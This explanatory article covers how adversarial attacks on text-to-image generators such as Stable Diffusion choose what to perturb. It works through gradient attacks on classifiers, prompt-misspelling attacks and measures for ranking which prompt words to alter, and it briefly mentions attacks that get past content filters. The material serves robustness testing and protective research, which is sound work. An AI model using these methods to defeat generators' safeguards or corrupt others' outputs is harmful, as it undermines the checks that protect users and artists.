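# How adversarial attacks on image generators choose what to perturb

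## How image generators work and where they can be attacked

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written prompt, another picture or random noise. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to a prompt, an input image or the training data that greatly changes the generated picture. A prompt may contain a dozen words, an input image hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a training set billions of pictures. A small change to most of these may have very little effect, so the attacker has to choose what to change. The part the attacker chooses is the attack target.

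Adversarial attacks on image generators have two legitimate uses. The first is robustness testing. People mistype prompts and phrase the same request in different ways, and developers want to know how much this changes the picture. The second is protective perturbation, where artists or photographers make faint changes to their own images so that generators cannot edit or imitate them well. Separate research tests the filters that block prohibited content in generated pictures.

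### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

Most attack research has used Stable Diffusion, a generator whose developers published its weights in 2022. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to its open release and very wide use. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the image, then expands the result into pixels. The sizes below are for version 1.

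A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *STEDiff* (2026), a paper on matching pictures more closely to their prompts, uses the example "a man riding a bicycle", in which each of the five words is one token. The tokenizer puts a start token in front and fills the rest of a fixed window of 77 places with end tokens, 71 in this case. Anything past the window is lost. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 entries and converts all text to lower case, so changing capitals doesn't affect the picture. A spelling mistake can change the picture a lot, because the vocabulary usually has no entry for the misspelt word and the tokenizer breaks it into pieces that may have little to do with the original.

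The text encoder then turns the 77 tokens into the prompt embedding, which consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. Stable Diffusion 1 takes its text encoder from CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. From each training batch of N pairs, the two encoders learn to give the N true pairs similar vectors and the N² − N mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group behind the release, describes the text encoder as fixed, meaning that training the generator did not alter it. Anyone who downloads the public CLIP weights therefore has an exact copy of this stage and can study how a change of wording moves the embedding without generating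 any images.

The encoder processes tokens from left to right, so each token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it. In "a man riding a bicycle", replacing "man" alters every vector from that position on, including those of all 71 end tokens, while replacing "bicycle" leaves the vectors for "a man riding a" unchanged. Changing one word therefore almost always changes the vectors of other tokens too. *STEDiff* reports that a single end token already carries a substantial share of the prompt's meaning. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) notes that CLIP's training compares images only with the vector at the end token, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors, some of which were not directly trained to carry meaning. The paper identifies this as a possible source of unintended behaviour.

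The picture, meanwhile, exists in compressed form. An image encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four channels, so a 512 × 512 colour image with 786,432 values becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 values. To train the model, the developers encode an image as a latent $z_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ and pick one of 1,000 noise levels $t$. They then mix the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

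The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so at the highest levels almost nothing of the image is left. The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type (it processes the latent at several resolutions), receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt embedding $c$, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise draws and noise levels:

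$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Nothing in this formula refers to what the picture shows. It has no label for "bicycle" and no mark for getting the bicycle right.

Words reach the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer that sits at several depths in the U-Net. In the formula that Rombach and colleagues give,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

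the queries $Q$ come from positions in the latent, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the token vectors ($d$ is the length of a query vector). Each position compares its query with all 77 keys, and the softmax turns the results into 77 weights that add up to 1. The position then takes in the average of the values under those weights. At the finest resolution there are 4,096 positions, so one such comparison gives a table of 4,096 by 77 weights. The column for "bicycle", laid out as a 64 × 64 picture, is that word's attention map, which some researchers read as evidence of where the word had its influence.

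To generate a picture, the program uses a seed, the number that fixes the random draw, to produce a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, a scheduler subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats. CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluation, and *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, uses 30. The same prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A tester who keeps the seed and settings and changes one word of the prompt can therefore attribute the difference in the picture to that word.

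Each step in fact involves two predictions, because of classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerating the difference. In the form common for Stable Diffusion, with an empty prompt $\varnothing$ and a guidance scale $s$,

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

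The guidance scale $s$, which Ho and Salimans write as $1+w$, is often set to 7.5; at $s=1$ there is no guidance. CompVis dropped the text from 10% of training examples for Stable Diffusion versions 1.3 and 1.4 so that the model could also make predictions without a prompt. Guidance brings the picture closer to the prompt but reduces variety (*Generative Models*, 2026). It also amplifies the effect of perturbing the prompt. For a given noisy latent, the prediction without a prompt does not depend on the wording, so if new wording shifts the prediction with the prompt by some amount, a scale of 7.5 shifts the combined prediction by 7.5 times that amount. The next step then starts from the altered latent.

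The method replaced an older one, classifier guidance, which pushed each step along the gradient of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans wrote that this resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, and that the samples might score well on classifier-based quality measures only because they fool a classifier.

After the last step an image decoder turns the 16,384 latent values into a 512 × 512 picture in a single pass.

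### The CLIP score

CLIP is also used to measure how well an image matches a text. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed judging captions by encoding the image and the text, taking their cosine similarity, replacing any negative value with zero and multiplying by 2.5. The cosines they saw ran from about 0 to 0.4, so they used this factor to stretch the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1. Other papers report the plain cosine, or a hundred times the cosine, so the same match can appear as 0.75, 0.3 or 30. Attack studies usually compare the new image with the original prompt and count a large drop in the score as success.

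Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions in which someone had swapped one noun for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That is good for an automatic measure, but it leaves about one pair in eight wrong on the kind of single-object change that an attack often produces. The test also used photographs, and generated pictures can fail in ways that photographs do not, such as a half-formed bicycle or a rider who merges into the frame.

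### Newer generators

The studies of Stable Diffusion mostly used versions 1.4 to 2.1, all from 2022. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have a larger CLIP text encoder than the one described above. Many generators in use in 2025 and 2026 have more than one text encoder. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), a paper on checking image-generation workflows for errors, lists the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of two or three in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also use T5, a far larger language model that learned from text alone. They replace the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image tokens attend to each other in shared layers, so there is no separate cross-attention to inspect. Autoregressive generators, such as the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025, differ even more from the versions studied. They predict a picture piece by piece, much as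 a language model predicts words, and a purely autoregressive model has no noisy latent.

A success rate on version 1.4 therefore measures how an attack does against one small text encoder and one kind of denoiser, though some of the result may carry over to newer generators. A misspelling that confuses the old CLIP encoder still confuses it inside FLUX, but FLUX also uses T5 to encode the prompt, and T5 may supply the right meaning. Only a test on FLUX can show whether it does. A method that needs only prompts and finished pictures works on any generator, while one that uses cross-attention maps or the noise loss has to be reworked for newer generators, or can't be used if they lack those signals.

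### What the attacker can change, and with what access

The prompt is the easiest place to attack, since every user can change it. Zhang and colleagues sort these changes by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. All of them are discrete, so an attacker can't make an arbitrarily small change and must choose from 49,152 possible tokens at each position in the window.

An input image offers finer control because its pixel values can change by amounts too small to see. When a user asks to edit a picture, the image encoder compresses it, the program typically adds noise up to some intermediate level, and the denoiser works from that noisy version, guided by a new prompt. Rombach and colleagues designed the compression stage to discard imperceptible detail, so a protective perturbation must be hard to see and still survive compression.

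The starting noise is a third possible target. Someone who runs the model can choose the seed or edit the 16,384 noise values directly, but a customer of a hosted service often can't do either.

Altering the training data is the slowest route, because the attacker has to do it before training begins. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that developers collect this data from many open sources, which may include poisoned images. They add that people share model weights freely on public platforms, so an attacker can also alter a model and redistribute it.

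What an attacker can compute depends on how much of the model they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which lists how strongly a number, such as a measure of how far the picture has changed, responds to a small change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to learn by trial and error, generating at least one picture per trial. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box case, in which the attacker can also read the U-Net's output at each step but not its parameters. Artists who protect their pictures cannot know which generator someone will use, so they have to compute the perturbation on a model they have and hope that it works on others.

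Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack on the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" succeeds if the generator produces any picture that doesn't fit the prompt, while a targeted attack aims for a particular output, such as a man riding a horse. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that get past safeguards, so their counts of targeted methods do not follow the wider definition used here.

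Untargeted results need a baseline because the generator also fails without an attack. CompVis lists legible text, faces and arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere among Stable Diffusion 1's weaknesses. If the original prompt gives the wrong picture for three seeds in ten and the perturbed prompt does so for four in ten, the attack has had very little effect.

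## What a classifier's gradient tells an attacker, and what a generator leaves open

Researchers worked out how to choose targets for attacks on image classifiers years before anyone attacked Stable Diffusion. A classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. An attacker who knows the correct label can measure damage by how far its probability falls, and can compute which pixel changes lower it fastest. A generated picture of a man riding a bicycle has no correct label, so the attacker needs another measure of damage.

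### Raising the loss on the correct label

A classifier first computes one score per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training, developers adjust a classifier's weights to lower the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the same loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute the gradient with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass.

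Suppose a toy three-class classifier gives a picture of a bicycle logits of 2 for "bicycle", 1 for "motorcycle" and 0 for "horse". The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is 0.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so the three derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The table below shows the rates at which three pixels affect the logits. For each pixel, multiplying each rate by the matching derivative and adding the products gives the gradient in the last column.

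| Pixel | Bicycle logit | Motorcycle logit | Horse logit | Loss on "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | 0 | +2 | 0 | +0.49 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Pixel C moves every logit, but it moves them equally, so the probabilities stay where they are. The attacker should darken A and brighten B. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this for all pixels at once, moving each by the same small amount $r$ in the direction that raises the loss:

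$$x' = x + r\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the logits become 1.5, 2.5 and 0, the classifier now gives "motorcycle" a probability of 0.69, and the loss rises to 1.37. The loss estimated from the gradient alone was 0.94, which is too low because the gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes.

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss on the label they want. If that label is "horse", the attacker should darken both A and B. This reverses the earlier change to pixel B, so even in this tiny model the right change to a pixel depends on the attacker's aim.

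The method works with changes too small to see because their effects add up. Suppose a linear score has 100,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every input changes by 0.007 with the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 7. If the changes are the same size but their signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.02. Goodfellow and his co-authors changed a photograph by 0.007 because that matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet, the network they attacked, misclassified it.

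An attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, moved each pixel by a quarter of its full range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network 89.4%. Training the stronger network on randomly perturbed digits made little difference, because random noise almost never changes a digit in the damaging direction. The network's error under attack was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training a larger version of the network on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

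Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The attack has held up better than this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space into regions where a network is exactly linear and found that a step in the attack direction crosses more of them than a step in a random direction.

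Projected gradient descent copes with the curvature by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of its allowed range. They ran the attack on individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses were nearly the same, but the perturbations were not. Any two were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed range, and the angle between them was close to 90 degrees. A successful perturbation is therefore a poor guide to which pixels matter, since another run may do the same damage with an almost unrelated pattern.

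### Picking individual pixels

Both of these methods change nearly every pixel a little. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to change few pixels and change them a lot, so they needed a ranking. They computed the Jacobian, the table of rates at which every output changes with every input. (The middle columns of the toy example are one.) For a wanted class $t$ they gave pixel $i$ the score

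$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if brightening the pixel raises the output $F_t$ and lowers the other outputs taken together, and zero if it doesn't. Plotted as a picture, these scores form an adversarial saliency map.

Very few single pixels both raise the target output and lower the others, so the attack searches for pairs. In one example, the first pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, while the second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. On MNIST, it made the classifier classify a digit as any chosen other digit 97.10% of the time, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average,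 or about 32 of 784.

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that some researchers compute the map from logits and others from softmax probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the sum of the others by the same amount, which makes the second condition redundant. The example pair above is possible only with logits.

The survey also calls the method very slow, although Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per digit. Both can be true because a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has more than 11 billion pairs of values.

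### Ranking words by the fall in the label's probability

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so attackers on text classifiers often skip the gradient and try each edit. Suppose a classifier gives "a slow film with a wonderful ending" a 0.90 probability of being a positive review. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.48, deleting "film" lowers it to 0.89, and deleting "slow" raises it to 0.96, which works against the attacker. The attacker therefore targets "wonderful" first, because deleting it causes the largest drop. This method needs only the output probabilities and takes one query per edit.

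Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, rank edits in this way. At each position, a language model proposes words that fit the context and could replace the present word, follow it or stand in for it and its neighbour. Each edit $a$ gets the score

$$s(a) = -p\big(y \mid a(x)\big),$$

which puts the edits in the same order as the fall in probability. The attack applies the best edit, then the next best, until the label changes. It succeeded on 79.7% of restaurant reviews and changed 10.3% of their tokens. On news articles it succeeded on 79.1% and changed 6.1%. Some rival attacks decide where to edit before considering what to put there, and tests in the same paper suggest that this costs them success. A word's importance depends partly on its replacement.

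The effects of single edits also don't simply add up. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, deleted nouns, verbs and adjectives from film reviews, using a second network to pick the most damaging combinations. At a deletion rate of 1%, the classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 54%, close to guessing. Higher rates, up to 15%, did less damage, so a second deletion can apparently undo the effect of the first.

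They also report that 81.7% of the successful attacks in an earlier random trial had removed at least one noun, and 77.5% at least one verb. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because each attack removed ten words, and nouns and verbs are so common that ten random words will usually include some whether or not the attack succeeds.

### Whether the gradient finds features that people would recognise

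A classifier's gradient measures local sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change to the current input would change the output. It can be a poor guide to which parts of a picture the classifier relies on. Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network to compute the logical AND of two inputs between 0 and 1, so the output should be high only if both inputs are. The output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), so the gradient there is very large. Near (1, 0) the gradient is almost zero, but the second input matters just as much, since raising it to 1 would reverse the answer.

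Even when the gradient is exact, the resulting pattern may mean nothing to a viewer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. For such a classifier, the sign of the weights is provably the most damaging perturbation of its size. This perturbation raised the error from 1.6% to 99%, but people can't readily see anything in it related to 3s or 7s.

One explanation is that such patterns are accidents of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued against this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

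$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0,$$

and robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

They claim that ordinary pictures contain many features that pass the first test but fail the second. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these features because they improve its accuracy.

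To test this, they built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that any viewer would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on untouched, correctly labelled photographs.

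If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should have scored about the 10% expected by chance. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original set. Some visible features might have leaked into the random version, since perturbing a dog towards "cat" could add a faint trace of a real cat. A second version, which gave every class one fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs, rules this out as the cause. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would have labelled all dogs in the test as cats, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

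This is strong evidence that gradients can lead an attacker to patterns that predict the label but that people can't recognise. However, Ilyas and colleagues mention constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the predictive patterns nonetheless belong to small parts of recognisable features, such as a cat's whiskers.

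Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise the most important objection for generators in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built CIFAR-10 training sets that held only the robust or only the non-robust features of a classifier, and trained models on them by four methods, including diffusion. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each model had learned, as a share of the accuracy with unmodified pictures. In the worst of the four cases, the robust features kept 79% of that accuracy and the non-robust ones 31%. The non-robust features did well only for models that had trained on labels. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained by different methods. A pattern that strongly affects a classifier may therefore have little effect on a generator.

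### Testing saliency maps

Many tools turn gradients into saliency maps, which highlight the supposedly important pixels for people to see. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the map again. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

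Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random, as did its combination with GradCAM. These maps looked convincing because they traced outlines, and a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

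Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave intermediate results. The signs in their maps were scrambled, but a bird's shape was still visible because it came from the photograph.

Later work has made these results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the pictures in the test. Guided Backprop also passed on tasks built so that each picture held several objects and only one decided the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may simply make gradients noisier, in which case a map could change even if it explained nothing to begin with. Researchers still use the checks, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A map that fails is no use for finding attack targets, but even one that passes may mark the wrong pixels,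 because passing shows only that the map depends on the model.

### A picture has no built-in direction

Let $G$ be a generator, $u$ its input and $J$ its Jacobian, with one row for every output value and one column for every input value. Backpropagation does not produce $J$ itself. It takes a list of weights $v$, one for each output value, and computes

$$J^\top v,$$

the rate at which the weighted sum of the outputs changes with each input. If the attacker has an objective $\ell$ that turns the outputs into a single number, $v$ is the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs, and $J^\top v$ is the gradient with respect to the inputs.

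For a classifier, the label determines $v$. In the toy example, $v$ was (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), which follows from the three probabilities and the correct label, "bicycle". For a generated picture, $v$ has 786,432 entries, one for each colour value, and nothing in the model determines them. The attacker can still differentiate the generator, but has to decide which change in the picture to measure.

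An attacker who computed the whole Jacobian would still have to decide how to compare its columns. For the digit classifier, the Jacobian has 784 × 10 entries. For Stable Diffusion 1, from the prompt embedding to the finished picture, it has 59,136 × 786,432, or about 46.5 billion, and backpropagation would need a separate pass for every colour value.

Suppose that a small change to input *a* moves one pixel by 3, and an equally small change to input *b* moves sixteen other pixels by 1 each. The Jacobian is the same however an attacker measures these changes, but the measure determines which input has the larger effect. The largest change to any pixel is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 3 for *a* and 4 for *b*. The plain sum is 3 for *a* and 16 for *b*. An attacker who cares only about the pixel that *a* changes can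 set $v$ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, which gives 3 for *a* and 0 for *b*.

None of these measures accounts for what the picture shows. Moving the bicycle a little to the left changes thousands of pixels, though the picture still fits the prompt, while removing a wheel may change fewer pixels.

An attacker who wants any change at all also faces a zero gradient at the start if the objective is the obvious one, the squared distance between the new picture and the original. In that case $v$ is twice the difference between the two pictures, which is zero before the attack begins. The attacker can start from a small random change instead, or look for the input change $\delta$ of fixed size that makes $\lVert J\delta\rVert$ largest. In the example, that $\delta$ changes only *b*, but only because the norm was Euclidean. A targeted attack avoids the problem because its $v$ comes from the difference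 between the current picture and the target, which is nonzero from the start.

### Random seeds, denoising steps and tokens

Because the picture depends on the seed, a word that changes it strongly with one seed may do little with another. To find changes that work in general, the attacker has to average over $N$ seeds:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top v_i$$

This multiplies the computation by $N$. It also rules out many choices of $v$, because the measure has to respond to content wherever it appears. The bicycle may be on the left with one seed and on the right with the next, so weights that pick out certain pixels don't mean the same thing from picture to picture.

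The length of the computation is another obstacle. With 50 steps and two noise predictions per step, one picture takes 100 runs of the denoiser. The prompt affects every step directly, and indirectly through the latent left by earlier steps. An exact gradient has to be traced back through all of these runs, and Zhang and colleagues identify the amount of computation this takes as the main difficulty with objectives measured on the finished picture.

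That computation gives the attacker a gradient for the token vectors, but the attacker still has to turn it into words. A small step along the gradient almost always moves a vector to a point that matches no token, and the nearest real token may be too far away for the gradient to be a good guide. The attacker also can't try every combination, because five free positions and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allow about 3 × 10²³ of them.

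### Substitutes for the label

Attackers use several objectives in place of the missing label. In the formulas below, $q$ is the original prompt, $q'$ is the edited prompt, and $I$ and $I'$ are the images they produce.

An outside classifier $f$ is the most direct substitute. It labels the original picture, and the attacker then raises its loss on that label:

$$\max_{q'}\; L\big(f(I'),\, \hat y\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(I)$$

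Zhang and colleagues' ATM attack does this. Its $v$ is the classifier's gradient with respect to the picture, which backpropagation carries through the generator. The attack is also subject to the classifier's limits. A classifier whose labels are all objects may give the same label to a man and a woman on a bicycle. A classifier's output may also change because of patterns that no viewer would notice, like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

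CLIP has no fixed list, so it can compare the new picture with the whole of the original prompt:

$$\min_{q'}\; \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(I'),\, E_{\text{txt}}(q)\big)$$

This covers anything a prompt can describe, as well as CLIP does, but CLIP is also open to attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) turns CLIP into a classifier by comparing a picture with "a photo of a ..." for each class, then makes small changes to the pixels to raise the loss on the correct class. Such an attack can change CLIP's classification while the picture looks much the same. An attacker has less control over single pixels when using a generator, so this kind of failure is harder to produce, but a low CLIP score still needs checking against the picture.

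It is far cheaper to skip the picture and compare the two prompts inside the text encoder:

$$\min_{q'}\; \cos\big(E_{\text{txt}}(q'),\, E_{\text{txt}}(q)\big)$$

Zhuang and colleagues, whose attack appears in the same survey as ATM, used this objective to choose five characters to add to a prompt. Computing the objective requires no denoising and no seed. The attacker assumes that a large change in the embedding will cause a large change in the image, and can test this only by generating images.

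Another approach compares two sets of pictures, one from each prompt. Gao and colleagues, also in the survey, used the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a function $k$ that scores how alike two pictures are:

$$\max_{q'}\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N}\Big[k(I_i,I_j) + k(I'_i,I'_j) - 2\,k(I_i,I'_j)\Big]$$

The value is high when pictures resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. This accounts for variation between seeds and needs no access to the model's weights, but each candidate prompt requires $N$ new pictures. Choosing $k$ also raises the earlier problem again, because someone has to decide what makes two pictures alike.

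The last substitute is the loss that the developers used to train the denoiser. An attacker who perturbs an input image can try to raise it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the perturbed image $x+\delta$. The attacker knows the true noise $\epsilon$ from having drawn it, just as an attacker on a classifier knows the correct label. The gradient at the denoiser's output is twice the difference between the predicted noise and the true noise, and one denoising step is enough to compute it. A high loss means that the denoiser predicts the noise badly for this image, but it doesn't show what will look different in the finished picture or whether a viewer would notice.

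## Ranking prompt words by removing them

Gao and colleagues (2023) adapted the word-deletion ranking used against text classifiers to image generators. Since a generated picture has no label, they compared pictures generated from the full prompt with those generated after removing one word. In a survey of papers posted before June 2024, Zhang and colleagues list their method as the only black-box untargeted attack on text-to-image diffusion models.

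### Finding the word, then altering it

Let $q$ be a prompt of $n$ words and $q_{\setminus i}$ the same prompt without the word $w_i$. The program generates $N$ pictures from $q$ and another $N$ from each of the $n$ shortened prompts. The influence score of a word is

$$\text{Influence}(w_i) = D\big(p(I\mid q_{\setminus i}),\; p(I\mid q)\big),$$

where $p(I\mid q)$ is the distribution of pictures that the generator produces from $q$ as the seed varies. $D$ measures how far two such distributions differ, and the program estimates it from the two sets of pictures.

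The program then takes the word with the highest score and makes five altered versions of it. It generates pictures from each of the five new prompts and keeps the version whose pictures differ most from the originals, again measured by $D$. If the difference passes a preset threshold, the attack stops. Otherwise it moves to the next word in the ranking, up to a fixed number of steps.

The alterations imitate mistakes people make. One rule produces typing errors ("blal" for "ball"), another swaps in characters that look alike ("ba11"), and a third uses spellings that sound alike ("bawl"). Gao and colleagues avoided replacing whole words because this tends to change the request, as when one existing method turned "a red ball" into "a red field".

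### Four measures of difference

Gao and colleagues tried four versions of $D$. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how alike pictures are within each set and across the two sets. To score the likeness of two pictures, Gao and colleagues used the cosine between their features, which come from a pretrained image encoder. If $f(I)$ is the feature vector of a picture, scaled to length 1, then $k(I,I') = f(I)\cdot f(I')$. Let $m$ be the average vector of the pictures from the original prompt and $m'$ that of the pictures from the changed one. The average likeness is then $\lVert m\rVert^2$ within the first set, $\lVert m'\rVert^2$ within the second and $m\cdot m'$ across the two, so

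$$\text{MMD}^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert m'\rVert^2 - 2\,m\cdot m' = \lVert m - m'\rVert^2.$$

The measure therefore depends only on the two averages. Suppose each picture has three feature coordinates. With the full prompt, half the pictures are at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and half at (0.8, −0.6, 0). After a word is removed, half are at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and half at (0.8, 0, −0.6). The ball might vary in size in the first set and in colour in the second. Both averages are (0.8, 0, 0), so the word scores zero even though the two sets have no pictures in common.

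The score responds only weakly to a change in the amount of variety. Because all the vectors have length 1, spreading them out shortens their average. If every picture starts at (1, 0, 0) and removing a word sends half of them to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and half to (0.8, −0.6, 0), the score is 0.04. If the removal sends all of them to (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score is 0.40, though each picture has moved just as far. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found that a prompt's keywords, length, sentence structure and richness of meaning all influence how much its pictures differ from one another. A Gaussian kernel, which scores likeness by the distance between features, would detect both kinds of change given enough pictures.

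The second measure is a two-sample t-test, a standard statistical test of whether two groups have the same average. It first reduces each picture to a single number, its CLIP similarity to the original prompt:

$$s_i = \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(I_i),\, E_{\text{txt}}(q)\big).$$

The statistic then compares the averages $\bar s$ and $\bar s'$ in relation to the variances $v$ and $v'$ within the two sets:

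$$t = \frac{\bar s - \bar s'}{\sqrt{(v+v')/N}}.$$

Written this way, $t$ is positive when the new pictures fit the original prompt less well. For example, if each set has 15 pictures whose similarities to the prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing "ball" lowers the average similarity from 0.28 to 0.25, $t$ is 4.1. If removing "under" lowers it from 0.28 to 0.27, $t$ is 1.4. If the standard deviations were 0.04, the score for "ball" would halve, because the same drop would be smaller relative to the variation between seeds.

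The t-test can miss image changes that have nothing to do with the prompt. If removing a word changes the image from noon to dusk and the prompt doesn't mention the time of day, the similarities may stay the same while the features that MMD uses shift a lot.

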